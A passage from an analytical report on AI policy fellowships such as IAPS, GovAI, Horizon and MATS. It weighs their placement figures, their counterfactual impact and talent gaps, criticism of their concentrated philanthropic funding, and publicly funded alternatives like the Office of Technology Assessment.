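| GovAI alumni | About 60% | People in a longer-term AI governance role a year after the fellowship | The number of alumni covered |
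| Horizon alumni | Over 90% | People who moved into full-time policy or government roles | The date of the count, and whether the roles involve technology |
| MATS survey respondents | 95% | People at an "AI safety org" | A definition, and the alumni who did not reply |
| Clay's nine fellowships | About 80% | People still working in AI safety | A formal definition, and alumni who did not list the fellowship |
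| IAPS's 2024 cohort | 42% | People who had started or accepted a new staff post within a year | Later moves |

GovAI counts only work in AI governance. The remaining 40% of its fellows are mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. A GovAI fellow who becomes a technical safety researcher therefore lowers GovAI's figure but would raise Clay's. GovAI also does not explain how it classifies its own one-year Research Scholars. If it treats that role as temporary, Vinay Hiremath, who became a Research Scholar after IAPS, would not count as a success on GovAI's measure, although the 42% figure for IAPS includes him.

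Horizon's figure covers any full-time role in policy or government. Its fellows have also usually spent at least a year in a policy office before looking for a permanent job, so it would be surprising if few of them stayed. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment for donors written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, found that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service, but Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The fellows it interviewed said that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. This is useful evidence, but from a small group.

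The main problem with the MATS figure is the survey behind it. MATS contacted its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and 123 replied, of whom the unsigned analysis covers 106. MATS claimed 446 alumni at around that time, so roughly a quarter replied. According to the analysis itself, the replies lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

Its figures are also inconsistent. The results by cohort imply that 101 of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. But the written summary puts 50% to 80% or more of respondents at AI safety non-profits or companies. It does not define these categories, and the lab column may well measure something other than current employment. The 95% figure is therefore not a reliable placement rate for MATS.

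The survey is more useful for understanding how a fellowship helps. Respondents most often said they gained better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). These benefits are self-reported, but all four could plausibly apply at IAPS, where fellows also work closely with a mentor.

Clay's estimate for frontier labs is much lower, at 4.5% of the people in his study, or about 30. It excludes people on the labs' safety teams, so the total must be higher if any alumni work on those teams. He produced the estimate quickly and did not break it down by company, role or fellowship, so it can't show whether IAPS alumni go to labs more or less often than others. His figure of 80% for people still in AI safety has similar limits because he used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted.

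ERA publishes no rate. It names 27 alumni and their employers, including four at GovAI, three at the UK AI Security Institute and one at IAPS. The 27 are fewer than one in seven of its fellows, and ERA chose them because they work on AI risk. The list is also not fully current, since it still has Dennis at GovAI, while ERA's longer profile has her at Microsoft.

GovAI's 60% is probably the best benchmark for IAPS, because the programmes are very similar and the figure has a fixed date. It falls between the 42% that IAPS's 2024 cohort had reached within a year and the looser figure of 67% that it has reached since. The cohort is so small that these differences are no reason to think either programme does better.

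## Praise and criticism of fellowships as a route into AI policy

Even a perfectly accurate placement rate would not show whether a fellowship made a difference, because some fellows would have found the same jobs without it. A fellowship's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Researchers cannot observe the latter, so they estimate it using a comparison group of similar people who did not take part, such as applicants who narrowly missed selection.

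### Do fellowships add people to the field?

None of the 17 programmes in Laura Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit had published such a comparison. Her audit covered Horizon, ERA and MATS, but not IAPS or GovAI. Only two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had stated before a cohort began how it would measure success. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on participants' own accounts of it. GovAI's 60% and IAPS's list of employers also lack a comparison group.

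Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes. She looked only at what the programmes had published, so she could have missed private evaluations. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had not released the results.

Participants' own estimates of a programme's effect are weak evidence because people can't easily know what they would otherwise have done. In figures MATS published in about 2024, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" is a weak claim. MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have got into the field anyway. Some of them would, but a person willing to work unpaid may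 still need a mentor and an introduction.

She counts a placement as growth only if the fellow would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. The Future Society's hires from IAPS could meet the first condition and still fail the second, if the runners-up would have done the jobs just as well. The second condition may be too strict, though, because the field also gains if a runner-up fills a different AI policy job that would have stayed empty.

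Testing the second condition means asking employers. Thomas-Walters suggests finding out how long vacancies stay open, and asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. A shortage of junior candidates would be surprising given how many people apply to IAPS, but many of those applicants may not have been ready for a job.

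For the first condition, she proposes a regression discontinuity design, which would compare applicants just above and just below the selection cutoff. Programmes usually score their applicants, but the scores are imprecise, so luck plays a large part in which applicants with such close scores get in. If those just above the cutoff are clearly more likely to work full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship is probably the reason. Most of the outcomes are visible on LinkedIn, so nobody would have to answer a survey, although a programme would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications this way.

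Small cohorts make this difficult. IAPS could compare its 29 fellows from 2025 with the 29 applicants who came closest to getting in. It might find 60% of the fellows in AI policy jobs against 40% of the others, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the fellowship had no effect. With 69 people in each group, the size of IAPS's first three cohorts combined, it would appear about one time in 50. Thomas-Walters would rather pool several programmes, but a pooled result could not show whether any particular programme works.

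Kidd mainly replied that MATS exists to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. On this view, getting someone into the field a year early is valuable even if they would have arrived eventually. MATS has limited evidence for this. In figures from about 2024, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a comparison with near-misses could also measure how long people take to find a first job.

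Kidd was less keen on choosing fellows at random from the best applicants, an idea another commenter had raised. MATS's mentors are volunteers who want the best people, and he thinks there are too few years left before human-level AI to risk a weaker cohort. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants.

Another commenter argued that selecting fellows is useful in itself because it saves employers the work of finding and assessing candidates, and Thomas-Walters agreed. The Future Society may be an example, since it hired three fellows it had hosted and had already seen them work. Employers would benefit in this way even if the programme had not added anyone to the field.

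A commenter who assesses applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, expects the best three people in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cutoff would miss them. When a different commenter suggested that a few fellows might account for most of the benefit, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. None of them offered data to settle the point. The cutoff still matters a great deal for IAPS's plan to run a much larger cohort in 2027, because if the applicants are of similar quality, most of the extra fellows will be people who would previously have just missed out.

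### Do they train the people who are scarce?

A fellowship does more good if it prepares people for jobs that employers struggle to fill. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field. She expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Technical organisations have plenty of promising juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them.

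Much less is known about policy. Żurek found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work and guessed that they produce several hundred graduates a year. She found almost no public information on what employers of these graduates need, and the fullest account dated from 2023. Newer, unpublished data pointed to a shortage of people who combine technical and policy skills, and of experienced political operators, who know how to get things done in government.

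MATS Research reached similar conclusions from interviews in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, though only a minority of the interviews were about governance. They said that many technically strong candidates did not understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how policy gets made. Candidates most lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. This is only partly independent support for Żurek's findings, because she relied heavily on MATS's publications and Kidd commented on her draft.

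The interviewees thought fellows would learn far more inside a congressional office, a government agency or a live policy negotiation than from a policy project done in isolation. This favours Horizon's design. IAPS falls in between because many of its fellows write reports but some join work already under way, as the 2024 fellows did on the EU's Code of Practice. Interviewees also said that three months is often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently, a problem that IAPS's extensions help with. Mentors could also write a standard evaluation for fellows to show employers. This would take little effort, and the interviewees said it would carry more weight than an ordinary academic reference.

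The growing share of Senior Fellows at IAPS makes sense given this evidence. A graduate can't gain the experience of working in government in twelve weeks, but a former official may be able to learn the main problems in AI policy in that time. Not every official is a political operator, though, and someone who ran a large programme well may never have had to win votes for a bill.

There is also a case for training generalists, the people who run projects, events and organisations. Kairos and Constellation, which support AI safety work, argue that generalists are now harder to find than researchers. They count about seven fellowships for people outside research, with around 300 places a year. They say that adverts for generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the main requirements. They were launching a residency for generalists at the time, so they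 had an interest in making this argument, but Żurek heard similar accounts.

IAPS's Applied track could help here, because employers say they have trouble finding people with both professional skills and knowledge of the field. The track will be less useful to graduates who have neither.

Nationality can also be a barrier. Żurek notes that some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, and that policy jobs are often tied to Washington or Brussels. A fellow who does excellent work remotely from another country may still be ineligible for the jobs that are hardest to fill.

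### Who shapes the policy workforce?

Most press criticism of AI policy fellowships has been about who funds them. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, although one of those fellows worked mainly on biotechnology. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

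Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from existing harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that licensing advanced AI, which some experts with Open Philanthropy funding supported, would protect the largest companies from competition.

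Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship does not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, while also saying it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

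Open Philanthropy published the names, backgrounds and host offices of its first 15 fellows in 2022, so Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the influence covert. The fellows' biographies also don't suggest a single outlook. One fellow had been an organiser with Data for Black Lives, which in 2023 helped hold a congressional briefing on AI and civil rights, partly as a counterweight to Open Philanthropy. Another went to a think tank to work on equity in civic technology. Even with disclosure on a website, though, someone reading a draft bill would not necessarily know that a donor had paid one of the people who worked on it.

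In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* raised similar concerns about export controls on advanced chips. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its supporters worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Senator Jim Banks, whose office had hosted a Horizon fellow, had introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for top chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so the episode shows that Horizon's fellow had access to the office, but not that the fellow influenced the bill. Horizon said that host organisations direct its fellows' work. By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones. This mix makes it hard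 to call the programme partisan, but a donor could still have influence in both parties.

In 2023 critics feared that Open Philanthropy's agenda would help the leading AI companies, but by 2026 some critics were making nearly the opposite complaint about the same donor. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, discusses a Bull Moose Project report on a network of donors around Coefficient Giving. An advocate quoted in coverage of the report said that such donors would make America fall behind in AI. Pixel Envy called that coverage deceptive. The dispute is about political spending in general and adds no evidence about fellowships.

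### What is known about IAPS's funding

IAPS has the same major funder as Horizon, but the reporting on Horizon is not evidence about IAPS. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced IAPS's early money through Rethink Priorities to Open Philanthropy. She placed IAPS in a tradition mainly concerned with AI displacing humans as the most powerful entities on the planet, and argued that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside that tradition. Her article predates the fellowship.

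Support from that funder has since grown. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records a grant of $11,510,081 over two years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2025. With the two 2024 grants, the total is about $15.3 million. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also gave $272,000 in 2025, plus a matching pledge of $300,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* entry.

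IAPS also refuses funding it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. Its ban on money from for-profit organisations stops an AI company from paying for the fellowship directly, but it doesn't exclude a donor who has invested in one. Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy. That removes the motive of personal profit, but his future giving then depends partly on how well Anthropic does.

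There is no public evidence that a donor has chosen an IAPS fellow or influenced a fellow's conclusions. Most fellows work for IAPS or a partner organisation, which puts them further from the drafting of laws than a Horizon fellow in a Senate office. If IAPS's outlook shapes its fellows, it probably does so through ordinary decisions about whom to select and what they work on. IAPS looks for people who are good at understanding what AI will lead to, and a selector could easily see better judgement in applicants who share the selector's own expectations. So a cohort that includes pilots, lawyers and professors could still agree about most of AI policy.

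The wider concern is how much of the field relies on one foundation. GovAI says most of its funding to date has come from Open Philanthropy, which also funds MATS. Żurek estimates that Open Philanthropy provides well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. Someone who goes from MATS to GovAI and then to IAPS has been at three organisations funded by the same foundation. GovAI asks its staff to withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict of interest, but rules like this can't correct a mistaken assumption that the whole field shares. More funders with different priorities would help correct such assumptions.

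### Public expertise as an alternative

Supporters and critics of Horizon agree that Washington has too few staff who understand technology. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that congressional aides often come to him with no instruction except that their boss wants to do something on AI. Companies readily explain the subject to them. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, on all issues. Without fellowships, lawmakers would probably depend more on company briefings, which would make the problem of outside influence worse.

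Other organisations can also run fellowships, as FAI does for conservative policy staff. More programmes would reduce any one donor's influence, but offices would still depend on outsiders to pay for expertise.

Congress used to have its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. The office produced about 750 reports under a politically balanced board of legislators. The law that authorised it is still in force but unfunded, according to Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back*. Zach Graves of FAI told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost close to $100 million a year. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild the office so that lawmakers have a good source of information besides the industry.

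A partial replacement has existed since 2019, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits public spending for Congress, set up a technology assessment team. The team has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. In *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, Graves and Schuman (2020) favoured both strengthening that team and reviving the old office, with each specialising in different work.

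Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships but asks why Congress, which has the power and the money, doesn't hire the experts itself. He says voters tend to assume that Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, attributes the long decline in congressional staffing mainly to Congress's cuts to its own budget.

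Public funding would make legislators rather than donors responsible for choosing the experts, though it would not remove politics, as the closure of the old office showed. Pay is a harder problem, because AI companies can offer far more than Congress. The UK has exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits for this reason.

New public jobs would still need good candidates, and fellowships could supply some of them. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, which moved that person from a donor-funded salary to a public one. In 2023, before IAPS had a fellowship, Peter Wildeford described what people do after a fellowship ends as a bottleneck. Permanent public jobs would also help with that.
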